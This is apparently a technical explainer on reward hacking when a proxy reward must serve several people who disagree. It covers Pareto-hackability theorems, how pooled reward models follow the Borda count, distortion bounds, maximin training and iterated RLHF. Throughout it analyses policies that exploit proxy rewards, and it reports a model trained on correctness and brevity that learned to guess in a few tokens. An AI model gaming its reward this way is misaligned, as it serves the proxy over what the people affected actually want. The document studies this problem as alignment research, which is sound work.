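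A reward can pass this test and still be Pareto-hackable. The proxy [1, 0.5, 1] is highest when the robot cleans the whole house, which is also best for both Anna and Ben. But if the robot switches from cleaning only the bedroom to cleaning the attic and the kitchen half the time each, the proxy return rises from 0.5 to 1 while both residents' returns fall from 1 to 0.5. Training could end at this worse policy if it stops early.

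### The near-triviality theorem with several references

On a policy set that contains an open set, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable with a non-trivial reward only if the two are equivalent. A non-trivial proxy that is unhackable with all references must therefore be equivalent to every non-trivial reference, so those references must be equivalent to one another. Anna's and Ben's rewards are not equivalent, so any non-trivial proxy is hackable against at least one of them.

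Suppose a proxy counts as hackable only if it is hackable against every reference. Leaving trivial rewards aside, a proxy is then unhackable only if it is equivalent to one of the references. Oddly, this makes the proxy [1, 1, 0], which ignores Ben, unhackable, while the compromise [1, 2, 1] is hackable.

A weighted sum with fixed weights is a single reward, so the theorem applies to it unchanged. But the choice of weights is open to the same disagreement. Doubling Ben's reward doesn't affect how he ranks policies, but it changes the equal-weight sum from [1, 2, 1] to [1, 3, 2]. A proxy equivalent to the old sum is hackable against the new one.

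Pareto-hackability gives a more interesting result. The following is a derivation from a standard theorem about linear inequalities, not a published theorem on reward hacking. On a policy set that contains an open set, a proxy avoids being Pareto-hackable exactly when at least one of these holds:

- the proxy is a non-negative weighted sum of the references, up to terms that change no comparison between policies;
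- the references conflict so directly that no change of policy lowers all of them.

### Proof with Gordan's theorem

As in the geometric proof for a single reference, let r̃ and r₁ to r_k be the parts of the reward vectors that affect comparisons between policies. The proxy is Pareto-hackable exactly when some step v in visit counts satisfies

⟨r̃, v⟩ > 0 and ⟨r_i, v⟩ < 0 for every i.

If two policies make the proxy Pareto-hackable, the difference between their visit counts is such a step. Conversely, if such a step exists, a small enough multiple of it leads from one available policy to another.

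Gordan's theorem, from 1873, states that for any vectors a₀ to a_k, exactly one of two things is true. Either some v has a positive dot product with all of them, or there are non-negative numbers λ₀ to λ_k, not all zero, with

λ₀a₀ + λ₁a₁ + … + λ_ka_k = 0.

The two can't both be true, because taking the dot product of this equation with v would give a positive number on the left and zero on the right. To show that at least one is true, we can look at all weighted averages of the vectors. If one of these averages is zero, its weights are the λs. Otherwise, let v be the average closest to zero. Then ⟨a_j, v⟩ ≥ |v|² for every a_j, since otherwise moving slightly from v towards a_j would give an average closer to zero. So v has a positive dot product with every vector.

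Now apply the theorem to r̃, −r₁, …, −r_k. If the proxy is not Pareto-hackable, there are non-negative λs, not all zero, with

λ₀r̃ = λ₁r₁ + … + λ_kr_k.

If λ₀ is positive, dividing by it makes r̃ a non-negative weighted sum of the references. If λ₀ is zero, the weighted references sum to zero. A step v that lowered all the references would make that sum's dot product with v negative, so no such step exists.

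The converse holds because a change that lowers every reference reward can't raise a non-negative weighted sum of them. If no change lowers every reference reward, no proxy can be Pareto-hackable.

With one reference, the result is the original near-triviality theorem: either the proxy is a positive multiple of the reference, or one of the two is trivial. With several references, the result also implies that a proxy is Pareto-hackable exactly when it is hackable against every non-negative weighting of them.

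The second exception is easy to trigger. If a third resident doesn't care about cleaning, no change lowers every resident's return, so no proxy is Pareto-hackable. A stricter definition avoids this by requiring only that the change lower the return on at least one reference and raise it on none. The weighted-sum condition stays the same, but the exception now applies only if every change that lowers the return on one reference raises it on another.

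### How many proxies pass

The non-negative weighted sums of Anna's and Ben's rewards have the form [a, a + b, b], so the bedroom must be worth exactly as much as the attic and the kitchen together. The reward [1, 1, 1], which counts clean rooms, is Pareto-hackable because it doesn't fit this form. If the robot stops cleaning the bedroom and instead cleans each of the other rooms 60 percent of the time, the count rises from 1 to 1.2, but each resident's return falls from 1 to 0.6.

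A proxy with randomly chosen room rewards has probability zero of meeting this condition exactly, so the theorem is nearly as restrictive with two references as it was before. Suppose we add a third reference for Carla, who cares about the attic and the kitchen, so her reward is [1, 0, 1]. A proxy with non-negative room rewards then passes whenever no room is worth more than the other two combined. For example, [1, 1, 1] passes, but [1, 0, 0] still fails. If the room rewards are random shares of a fixed total, a quarter of all proxies pass.

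Adding a reference can never make a safe proxy Pareto-hackable, because a harmful change would have to lower one more return. More proxies therefore count as safe when people disagree more. Adding Carla's reward doesn't make [1, 1, 1] any better for Anna or Ben, but the change that lowers both of their returns raises Carla's from 0 to 1.2, so that change no longer counts as hacking.

### Harsanyi's theorem

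A weighted sum of individual rewards also appears in Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem for policies. Suppose that each person's preferences and the group's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is, a condition called *Pareto indifference*. Then the group's value function must be a weighted sum of the members' value functions, plus a constant.

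Some of these weights may be negative. Pitis deliberately allows this so that the group can oppose a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. In the robot's house, [1, 0, −1] is Anna's reward minus Ben's, so it satisfies Pareto indifference. It is still Pareto-hackable, through the same switch from the bedroom to the attic as [1, 0, 0]. To rule out negative weights, Harsanyi's theorem needs a further axiom, such as that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer.

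The derivation from Gordan's theorem uses only strict comparisons and gives non-negative weights directly. Pareto indifference then follows whenever some change lowers everyone's return. For example, suppose the proxy also rewards the robot for playing music, which neither Anna nor Ben cares about. The robot could play more music and clean slightly less, which would raise the proxy return and lower both Anna's and Ben's returns.

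*Servant of Many Masters (2017)* derives a version for best policies instead of whole rankings. If two people have the same beliefs about the environment, a policy is Pareto-optimal for them exactly when it maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities.

If people's beliefs differ, a fixed weighted sum can't produce every Pareto-optimal policy. The weights have to shift as the agent makes observations. Each person's weight is multiplied by the probability they had given to what the agent observed. If Anna gave an observation a probability of 0.9 and Ben gave it 0.3, Anna's weight triples relative to Ben's.

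Rewards with different discount factors also cause problems. In an example from Pitis, someone chooses each day between play and work. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. A designer might add the two rewards and use 0.9 for both. The table compares two plans.

| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|
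| Play on day 1, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Work on day 1, play on days 2 and 3, then always work | 0.375 | 2.49 | 3.34 |

The proxy ranks the second plan higher, although that plan is worse for both objectives. The proxy is therefore Pareto-hackable even though its reward is the sum of the two references' rewards, because its return isn't the sum of their returns. Pitis proves that, when discount factors may differ, no general method that satisfies the axioms can combine such objectives into a single reward on the original states. The combined reward must depend on the past, and Pitis shows that one extra parameter per objective is enough.

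### Rankings that no single reward can express

A group might also reject weighted sums on principle. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider any rule that turns the returns J₁ to J_k into a ranking of policies. They prove that if a single reward can reproduce the ranking, then some weighted sum of R₁ to R_k, possibly with negative weights, can too. They call this an analogue of Harsanyi's theorem, but it doesn't follow from the original, which assumes finitely many outcomes and considers every lottery over them. In a given environment, policies can produce only some distributions over what may be infinitely many runs.

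The paper requires the reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies because training often ends at a suboptimal policy. Reproducing only the best policy would be easy, since any deterministic, stationary policy is optimal under some reward. The paper then works out when a single reward can reproduce four common rules.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single reward suffices |
|---|---|---|
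| Worst-off | by the smallest return | the same reference has the smallest return under every policy |
| Strict priority | by J₁, with ties broken by J₂, and so on | the non-trivial references are all equivalent or opposite |
| Thresholds | by how many references reach a set return | no change of policy crosses a threshold |
| Constraint | by J₁ up to a set return, then by J₂ | the two references are equivalent, or J₁ never crosses the set return |

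A proxy that can't reproduce a ranking might still avoid reversing it. Whether it can depends on the rule.

#### The worst-off rule

Under the worst-off rule, reversals are again nearly unavoidable. Near any policy that gives Anna strictly less than Ben, the rule ranks policies by Anna's return, so an unhackable, non-trivial proxy must be equivalent to her reward. By the same reasoning near a policy that gives Ben strictly less, the proxy must also be equivalent to his reward, which is impossible because the two rewards are not equivalent. The same argument applies to any two non-trivial, non-equivalent references that each have the strictly smallest return somewhere in an open part of the policy set.

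For example, always cleaning the attic has a return of 1 under the proxy [1, 2, 1], but Ben gets nothing. Cleaning the attic 40 percent of the time and the kitchen another 40 percent has a proxy return of only 0.8, but each resident gets 0.4.

As an intuition for why no single reward expresses the worst-off rule, Skalse and Abate suggest that the best policy may have to remember how much of each reference reward it has collected so far. Memory isn't strictly necessary, because Laroche and colleagues show that every policy has a stationary counterpart with the same visit counts. But the best policy may have to randomize. If the robot had time for only one room, Anna wanted only the attic and Ben wanted only the kitchen, a coin toss would be best under the worst-off rule. A single reward never requires randomizing, because at least one deterministic policy is always optimal under it.

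The rule also requires returns on a common scale, since doubling Ben's reward can change who is worst off. Liu and colleagues' worst-case training avoids this problem because every candidate reward has the same mean and standard deviation under the base policy, so neither affects which policy is best. A variant limits the candidates to weighted sums of known features, so the designer can also see which features produce the worst case.

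This standardization makes sense when the references are guesses about one true reward. If they were the rewards of different people, it would give someone who barely cares about cleaning as much influence as someone who cares a great deal.

#### Strict priority

Suppose Anna's reward has strict priority and Ben's only breaks ties. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is then unhackable, because any change that raises Anna's return also moves the policy up the priority ranking. The proxy is non-trivial, and it isn't equivalent to that ranking, because it leaves ties that Ben's reward would break. So the near-triviality theorem does not hold for this kind of reference, even when all policies are allowed.

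The proof by mixing relies on every policy tying with some mixture of the best and the worst policy, which holds for an ordinary reward. Under strict priority there may be no tie, because the mixture that matches a policy in Anna's return may differ from it in Ben's. Strict priority also violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, since a one-in-a-million chance of a clean attic outranks a kitchen that is certain to be clean.

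This failure doesn't help designers much. On a set that contains an open set, the only non-trivial proxies that are unhackable against the priority ranking are those equivalent to Anna's reward, and they give the robot no reason to clean the kitchen. A designer might try to include Ben with a tiny weight, as in [1, 1.001, 0.001], but that proxy is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning only the attic, one time in 2,000, to always cleaning the kitchen, the proxy return rises from 0.0005 to 0.001 while Anna's return falls to zero.

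### Two references and one baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares the proxy-optimal policy with a base policy, so whether the proxy-optimal policy counts as hacking can also depend on the reference reward. In the earlier example with actions x, y and z, always picking z counted as hacking because z had a true reward of −1. Suppose a second judge agrees about x and y but values z at +1. The proxy is positively correlated with both judges' rewards under the base policy (about 0.83 and 0.98), so it satisfies the first part of the definition for each judge.

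| How the two policies are judged | Base policy | Always z | Is always z worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, z worth −1 | 0.485 | −1 | yes |
| Second judge, z worth +1 | 0.505 | 1 | no |
| Average of both judges, z worth 0 | 0.495 | 0 | yes |
| Smaller of the two returns | 0.485 | −1 | yes |

The proxy, base policy and trained policy are the same in every row. Under a weighted average, always picking z stops counting as hacking once the second judge has at least three quarters of the weight. If hacking requires both judges to be worse off than under the base policy, always picking z doesn't count as hacking.

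A designer would report clear reward hacking if they had only the first judge's labels, but an improvement if they had only the second's. More data from either judge would not change these verdicts.

### Is avoiding Pareto-hackability enough?

Pareto-hackability is a weak test. A proxy passes if every change that raises its return leaves at least one reference return no lower, however much the others fall. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives Ben no weight and passes. So does [1, 1.001, 0.001], although its return rises if the robot goes from always cleaning the kitchen to never cleaning it and cleaning the attic one time in a hundred. Ben loses 1 from this change and Anna gains 0.01. In a house with a thousand residents, a change that harms 999 of them doesn't count as hacking if it helps the other one.

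Li and colleagues' experiments with correctness and brevity show the same weakness. The sum of these two rewards weights both non-negatively, so it can't be Pareto-hackable with respect to them. Yet the model trained on this sum stopped working through problems and guessed in a few tokens. Li and colleagues judge success by an unknown true reward, and they note that Pareto optimality among the rewards is therefore not sufficient.

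A proxy can't be safe against every reference once two non-trivial references are not equivalent, so demanding this isn't a workable alternative. Pareto-hackability at least identifies proxies that nobody has a reason to defend, and it doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's. It also excludes some proxies that look reasonable, such as counting clean rooms for Anna and Ben.

We can make the condition stricter by limiting how much one person may lose for another's gain. Choose a number c of at least 1, and replace Anna's and Ben's rewards with two mixtures:

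S₁ = cR₁ + R₂ and S₂ = R₁ + cR₂.

If Anna gains g and Ben loses l, S₁ changes by cg − l and S₂ by g − cl. Both fall exactly when Ben loses more than c times what Anna gains. The same holds with their roles reversed. A proxy that is not Pareto-hackable against S₁ and S₂ therefore never rewards either kind of change.

By the result above, these proxies are the non-negative weighted sums of S₁ and S₂. In terms of the original rewards, neither person's weight may be more than c times the other's. With c = 3, the compromise [1, 2, 1] passes and [1, 1, 0] fails. At c = 1, the two mixtures coincide, so there is a single reference, the equal-weight sum. As c grows, the condition approaches the original one.

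Unlike Pareto-hackability, a limit of this kind needs a common scale for Anna's and Ben's returns. Someone has to decide how much a clean attic for Anna counts against a clean kitchen for Ben, because Anna's and Ben's rankings of policies don't contain that information.

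## Gold rewards built from people who disagree

Limiting how much one person may lose for another's gain requires choosing weights openly. When developers fit a gold reward to many people's comparisons, nobody chooses the weights, but the fitting procedure still determines how every conflict is resolved. Gao and colleagues' gold model came from InstructGPT, whose reward models learned from the pooled comparisons of many labellers. Interpreting such a gold score requires knowing how the fit combines the preferences of people who want different things.

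### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything, such as the labeller's identity, that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning a comparison with one of the others.

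The result assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. At the best fit, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which means that each option's predicted win rate equals its observed one:

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the option with the higher Borda count also has the higher score.

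Suppose the robot has time to clean only one room. Five people live in the house, and in every comparison each person chooses the room they value more.

| Room | Value to each of three residents | Value to each of the other two | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| attic | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0 |
| kitchen | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| bedroom | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.20 | −1.24 |

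The attic has the highest average value and beats each of the other rooms by three votes to two. The kitchen loses to the attic, but it has the highest Borda count because all five residents prefer the kitchen to the bedroom. A robot that maximizes the fitted score always cleans the kitchen, which gives an average value of 0.42 instead of the attic's 0.68. The fitted model also predicts that the kitchen beats the attic 58 percent of the time, but the true figure is 40 percent.

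Here the Borda count ranks a compromise above the majority's first choice. It can also put a majority's preferences above those of people with more at stake. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. The pooled reward then ranks this information low, although it matters a great deal to the few who need it.

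The pooled ranking equals the ranking by average utility if, for example, people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same, reasonably regular distribution for each option. The house doesn't meet this condition, because the deviations are much larger for the attic than for the kitchen.

### Sampling, cleaning and strategy

The pooled ranking also depends on how developers collect the data. If they draw both plans in each comparison independently, the kitchen comes first only when the bedroom makes up more than a fifth of the plans drawn. With three nearly identical attic plans, three kitchen plans and one bedroom plan, the attic comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the same shift can easily happen with text.

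Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the fitted model then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, a different voting rule known as Copeland's rule. In the house example, this rule also puts the attic first.

Labellers can exploit the rule as well. If the three attic supporters claim to prefer the bedroom to the kitchen, the kitchen's Borda count drops to 0.4 and the attic wins with 0.6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that people who understand the rule can influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide.

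Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. If the three attic supporters valued a clean attic at 0.35 instead of 1, they would still make the same choices, but the attic's average value would fall to 0.29, the lowest of the three options.

Developers can at least detect some disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. They tested the models on a dataset in which half the labels favored helpfulness and half favored harmlessness, without marking which was which. The answers themselves explained 0.53 of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves.

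The distributions also helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. A different version of the distributional model did so for 13 percent when it judged answers by a very low point of their distribution. Its accuracy on harmless prompts was 66 percent, compared with the ordinary model's 68 percent.

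A spread of scores still doesn't show which people prefer which answers. It can also be hard to estimate from comparisons, so *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds two coarse labels per answer to make the average and the spread identifiable.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. In the house, this ratio is 0.68/0.42, or about 1.6, for the pooled optimum.

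Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the worst case for people whose choices are partly random. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses an option worth u over one worth v with probability 1/(1 + e^−b(u − v)). The larger b is, the more reliably choices follow utilities.

If each person contributes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

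(b/2) · (1 + e^−b)/(1 − e^−b)

on some populations. *Nash learning from human feedback* attains this bound in the limit of unlimited data. It fits no reward and instead looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons.

The proof that Nash learning does no worse rests on one inequality. Call the probability of winning minus the probability of losing the *margin*, and let s = (1 − e^−b)/(1 + e^−b) be the margin of an option worth 1 over an option worth 0. For any u and v between 0 and 1,

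margin of u over v ≤ (b/2)·u − s·v.

The Nash policy has average utility W, and the policy with the highest average utility has W\*. No policy beats the Nash policy, so its average margin against the other is at least zero. Averaging the inequality over people and options gives 0 ≤ (b/2)·W − s·W\*, so W\*/W is at most b/(2s), which equals the bound above.

In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove an upper bound exactly twice as large for the pooled optimum without a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues had already shown that the pooled optimum's distortion can come close to b when b is large, so there is little room to lower the bound.

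| b | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for the pooled optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

Worst-case distortion rises as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the better option reveals nothing about how much better it is. If people report exact rankings, distortion has no fixed limit. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) restates a result that, on some rankings, every rule has distortion of at least order √d, where d is the number of features that describe an option.

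The pooled reward does much worse under a KL limit, where the policy depends on the size of the score differences as well as their order. Gölz and colleagues show that distortion can then grow exponentially with b. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed b. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in both cases, measured against the best policy within the same KL limit.

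These are worst cases, so they don't predict the loss for a typical population. They also concern only the average. In the house example, the policy produced by Nash learning always cleans the attic, and the two residents who want the kitchen get 0.2 each.

### Separate rewards and the worst-off group

A developer can instead fit a separate reward to each group and train the policy for whichever group is worst off. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first assigns each labeller to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains one policy to maximize the lowest of the groups' average rewards.

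They also prove a lower bound on what a group loses when the policy follows a single pooled reward. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

In the experiments, GPT-4 simulated labellers with two opposing sets of preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72 and 42 percent. A policy trained on the reward model from the unequal groups beat the untrained model in 55 percent of comparisons by the majority's standard and 45 percent by the minority's. The maximin policy reached 57.5 and 60 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

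The maximin rule guarantees the worst-off group as much as any policy can, if the group rewards are correct and training finds the optimum. In the house example, the robot would clean the attic 27 percent of the time and the kitchen 73 percent. Each resident would get 0.49, well below the best average of 0.68.

To apply the rule, developers need to know which labels came from the same person and how many groups to look for. They also need a common scale for the groups' rewards, which the labels don't provide. If we add 0.3 to all the scores of the two kitchen supporters, their choices stay the same, but the robot now cleans the attic 55 percent of the time.

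Data with only one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of preferences.

### Ensembles that reproduce the disagreement

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit a weighted collection of reward functions without using people's identities or groups. The collection is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. In the house example, one function ranks attic, kitchen, bedroom and has weight 0.6, and another ranks kitchen, bedroom, attic and has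 weight 0.4. Together they match the vote shares for every pair exactly.

Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But Halpern and colleagues prove that an approximate collection can be small, since a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average squared error of ε. They build such collections one function at a time, training each new function on the remaining error. In their experiments, these collections matched people's votes more closely than the best possible single reward.

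A calibrated collection needn't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose the residents of a house split evenly on every pair of rooms. Half of them may rank the rooms attic, kitchen, bedroom and the other half the reverse, so the kitchen is everyone's second choice. The pairwise votes would be the same if half ranked them kitchen, attic, bedroom and the other half the reverse, but then the attic would be everyone's second choice. The calibration target can't distinguish between these cases.

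Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing functions that disagree unusually often with the population worsens calibration by a limited amount. They intend this to protect against extreme views, but the same test could remove a small minority with ordinary though distinctive preferences.

Having a collection of reward functions also doesn't settle how the system should use them. Halpern and colleagues suggest training one policy per function and then showing users several answers, letting them choose a policy, or picking a policy at random according to the weights. The first two options avoid declaring a single answer best. The third represents each view in proportion to its weight, but a user may get an answer suited to someone else's view.

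A system that has information about its users can give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case. Its method gives every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, the same optimal distortion bound that Nash learning gives the whole population. The method needs only one comparison per person, but it needs more data as the smallest group's share shrinks, and the system must have each user's group memberships when it answers. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

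### One overoptimization curve per group

Suppose two groups use the same chatbot, and a developer has a separate gold reward for each group. The developer optimizes one proxy by best-of-n sampling and scores every answer with both gold rewards. Each gold reward follows the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n, d(α − βd), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. For illustration, α is 1 for both groups, and β is 0.2 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

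| n (approximate) | d | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 180,000 | 3.33 | 1.11 | −1.11 | 0 |

Further optimization raises both groups' rewards up to 12 samples and lowers both beyond about 1,400. In between, group A's reward rises while group B's falls, and by the time A's reward peaks, B's has dropped back to its starting value. Whether the policy is overoptimized in this range therefore depends on whose reward we use.

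If the single gold reward were the average of the two groups' rewards, the developer would see one smooth curve that peaks at 43 samples. The curve would not show that group B's reward falls after 12 samples. A maximin developer would stop at 12, where the lower of the two groups' curves peaks. If the developer could use 1,400 samples for group A and 12 for group B, the average would be 0.94 instead of 0.83.

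The average of two such curves has the same form, with α and β averaged, so a good fit to the formula is not evidence that people agree. The gold reward in the table is a true average, but a gold model fitted to pooled comparisons follows the Borda count instead, so its curve might not peak at 43, or even between 12 and 1,400.

Chakraborty and colleagues give a simple example of such a divergence. In their data for a small language model, 80 percent of the preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. Training the model on a single reward made its reviews much more positive but left them longer than the minority wanted.

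### Adopting one aggregate as the reference

One reply is that a society can set a standard without everyone agreeing. Legislatures and budget committees regularly settle on one policy for people who want different things. The users of the chatbot could decide, by a procedure they accept, to judge it by the equal-weight average. The optimum is then 43 samples, and the users have agreed to accept B's losses between 12 and 43 samples in exchange for A's gains.

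A fixed weighted sum of people's rewards, as in Harsanyi's theorem, is itself a single reward. If it is the adopted standard, the definition of hackable pairs, the near-triviality theorem and the overoptimization curve all apply. They also apply to a frozen gold model fitted to pooled comparisons, because it gives each answer one number. Fewer of them apply under a maximin standard, because generally no single reward ranks policies the same way.

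People can still disagree about how to combine the rewards. If the users decide to count B's rewards double, the optimum moves from 43 samples to about 25. They also have to decide who counts as a user and whose labels to collect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* treats such choices as normative. It objects that fitting a single reward makes them implicitly and hides how the conflicts were resolved.

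Adopting a standard doesn't provide a way to measure it either. If the users choose average utility, a gold model trained on pooled comparisons is the wrong way to measure it, and the distortion bounds limit how well any method can do with one comparison per person. Ratings on a common scale would measure the average directly if people used the scale in the same way.

The decision also leaves each group's own reward unchanged. People in group B can accept the procedure as fair and still be right that the chatbot serves them worse beyond 12 samples.

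## Revising the proxy while the true reward stays fixed

Even if everyone accepts one reward as the standard, developers still have to approximate it with a proxy, and they usually correct the proxy as they find its faults. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, for example, a person keeps updating an incomplete proxy while utility stays the same. Because the standard doesn't change, every definition and theorem so far applies to each version of the proxy.

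A corrected proxy is therefore usually still hackable when all policies are allowed, but correcting it can reduce how much true return optimization loses.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

A reward model usually learns from the base policy's answers, so its scores are less reliable for the unfamiliar answers that an optimized policy gives. Many developers therefore repeat reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests this with a fixed gold model in place of people. Each round has four steps:

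1. The latest policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. A gold model with 7 billion parameters picks the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers train a new proxy with 70 million parameters on the labels, always from the same starting checkpoint.
4. They optimize a policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps.

The experiments ran for four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every configuration, and compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next.

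| Design choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything pooled | pooling did best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Reward models | latest only, average score, lowest score, or averaged model weights | little difference at 70 million parameters; average and lowest scores improved most at 160 million |
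| Starting policy | base policy, last round's policy, or a blend of earlier policies | the base policy was the most robust |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed at high KL divergence and turned negative beyond a KL of about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive there under all three ways of handling the data, as long as training restarted from the base policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round. But for most methods, the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

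Pooling gives the fourth proxy 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the amount of data probably explains part of its advantage. But proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first proxy, so labelling answers from the optimized policy helps too. The pooled dataset doubles in the second round but grows by only a third in the fourth round, which may contribute to the levelling off.

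A better proxy doesn't necessarily fix a policy that has already exploited a worse one. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The researchers attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied, which leaves later training few different answers to learn from. Blending the weights of earlier policies helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

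Average scores also don't show some of the remaining error. The researchers standardized the proxy and gold scores and compared their full distributions. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, once the policy was producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

More rounds might not remove this error. The process would settle if it reached a *performatively stable* reward model, one that retraining would reproduce after a policy had been optimized against it. A theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if, among other things, small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Policy optimization generally violates this condition. For example, changing a cleaning robot's proxy from [1, 1, 0.001] to [1, 1, −0.001] makes it switch from always cleaning the kitchen to never cleaning it.

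Pooling also benefits from the fixed gold model, since a label from the first round is still correct in the fourth.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start from a reward that a designer wrote by hand and add a learned correction g:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

In each round, they train a policy on the current r̂, collect preferences comparing its runs with the base policy's, and fit g to all the preferences so far.

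Preferences alone don't determine the correction g. If the proxy ranks the wrong run higher, g can lower that run's reward or raise the better run's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties to the usual preference loss. One keeps g near zero on both runs when the original proxy ranked them correctly. The other keeps g near zero on the preferred run when the proxy ranked them wrongly, so that g mostly lowers the reward of overrated behaviour. Both penalties weaken over time in case the proxy has other kinds of error.

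The following invented example, similar to one in the paper, has four actions and a base policy that always picks c.

| Action | Original proxy | Repaired proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| b | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first policy picks a. A judge prefers c to a, so the correction lowers the proxy reward for a below that for c. The next policy picks b. The judge and the proxy both rank b above c, so the correction stops there. The system now does better than the base policy but never tries d, the best action.

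### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem on reward hacking states that if the optimal policy for the repaired reward is the same in two successive rounds, that policy's true return is at least as high as the base policy's. The theorem doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing.

The theorem measures each run by its *regret*, which adds up, with discounting, how far each action falls short of the best action available at that point. Its main assumptions are:

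- labels contain no noise and always favour the run with less regret under the true reward;
- the data contain every run that either policy can produce, and a label for every pair across the two policies;
- the repaired reward, when runs are compared by regret, reproduces all the labels.

Because the policy didn't change, the data already include comparisons of all its runs with all the base policy's runs. The policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward, and none is worse than any of the base policy's runs. The labels agree with the repaired reward, so none of the policy's runs has more regret under the true reward than any of the base policy's runs. A policy's true return equals the best possible return minus its average regret, so this policy's true return is at least as high as the base policy's.

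Regret matters here because luck does not affect it. A run of the best policy can have a low return by chance, but its regret is always zero.

The assumption of complete data is very strong. If any possible run of the base policy has zero true regret, the same proof shows that the settled policy must be optimal. A base policy that acts at random will sometimes produce such a run. But with four moves available at each of 100 steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible action sequences, and nobody can label them all.

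### Experiments with repaired rewards

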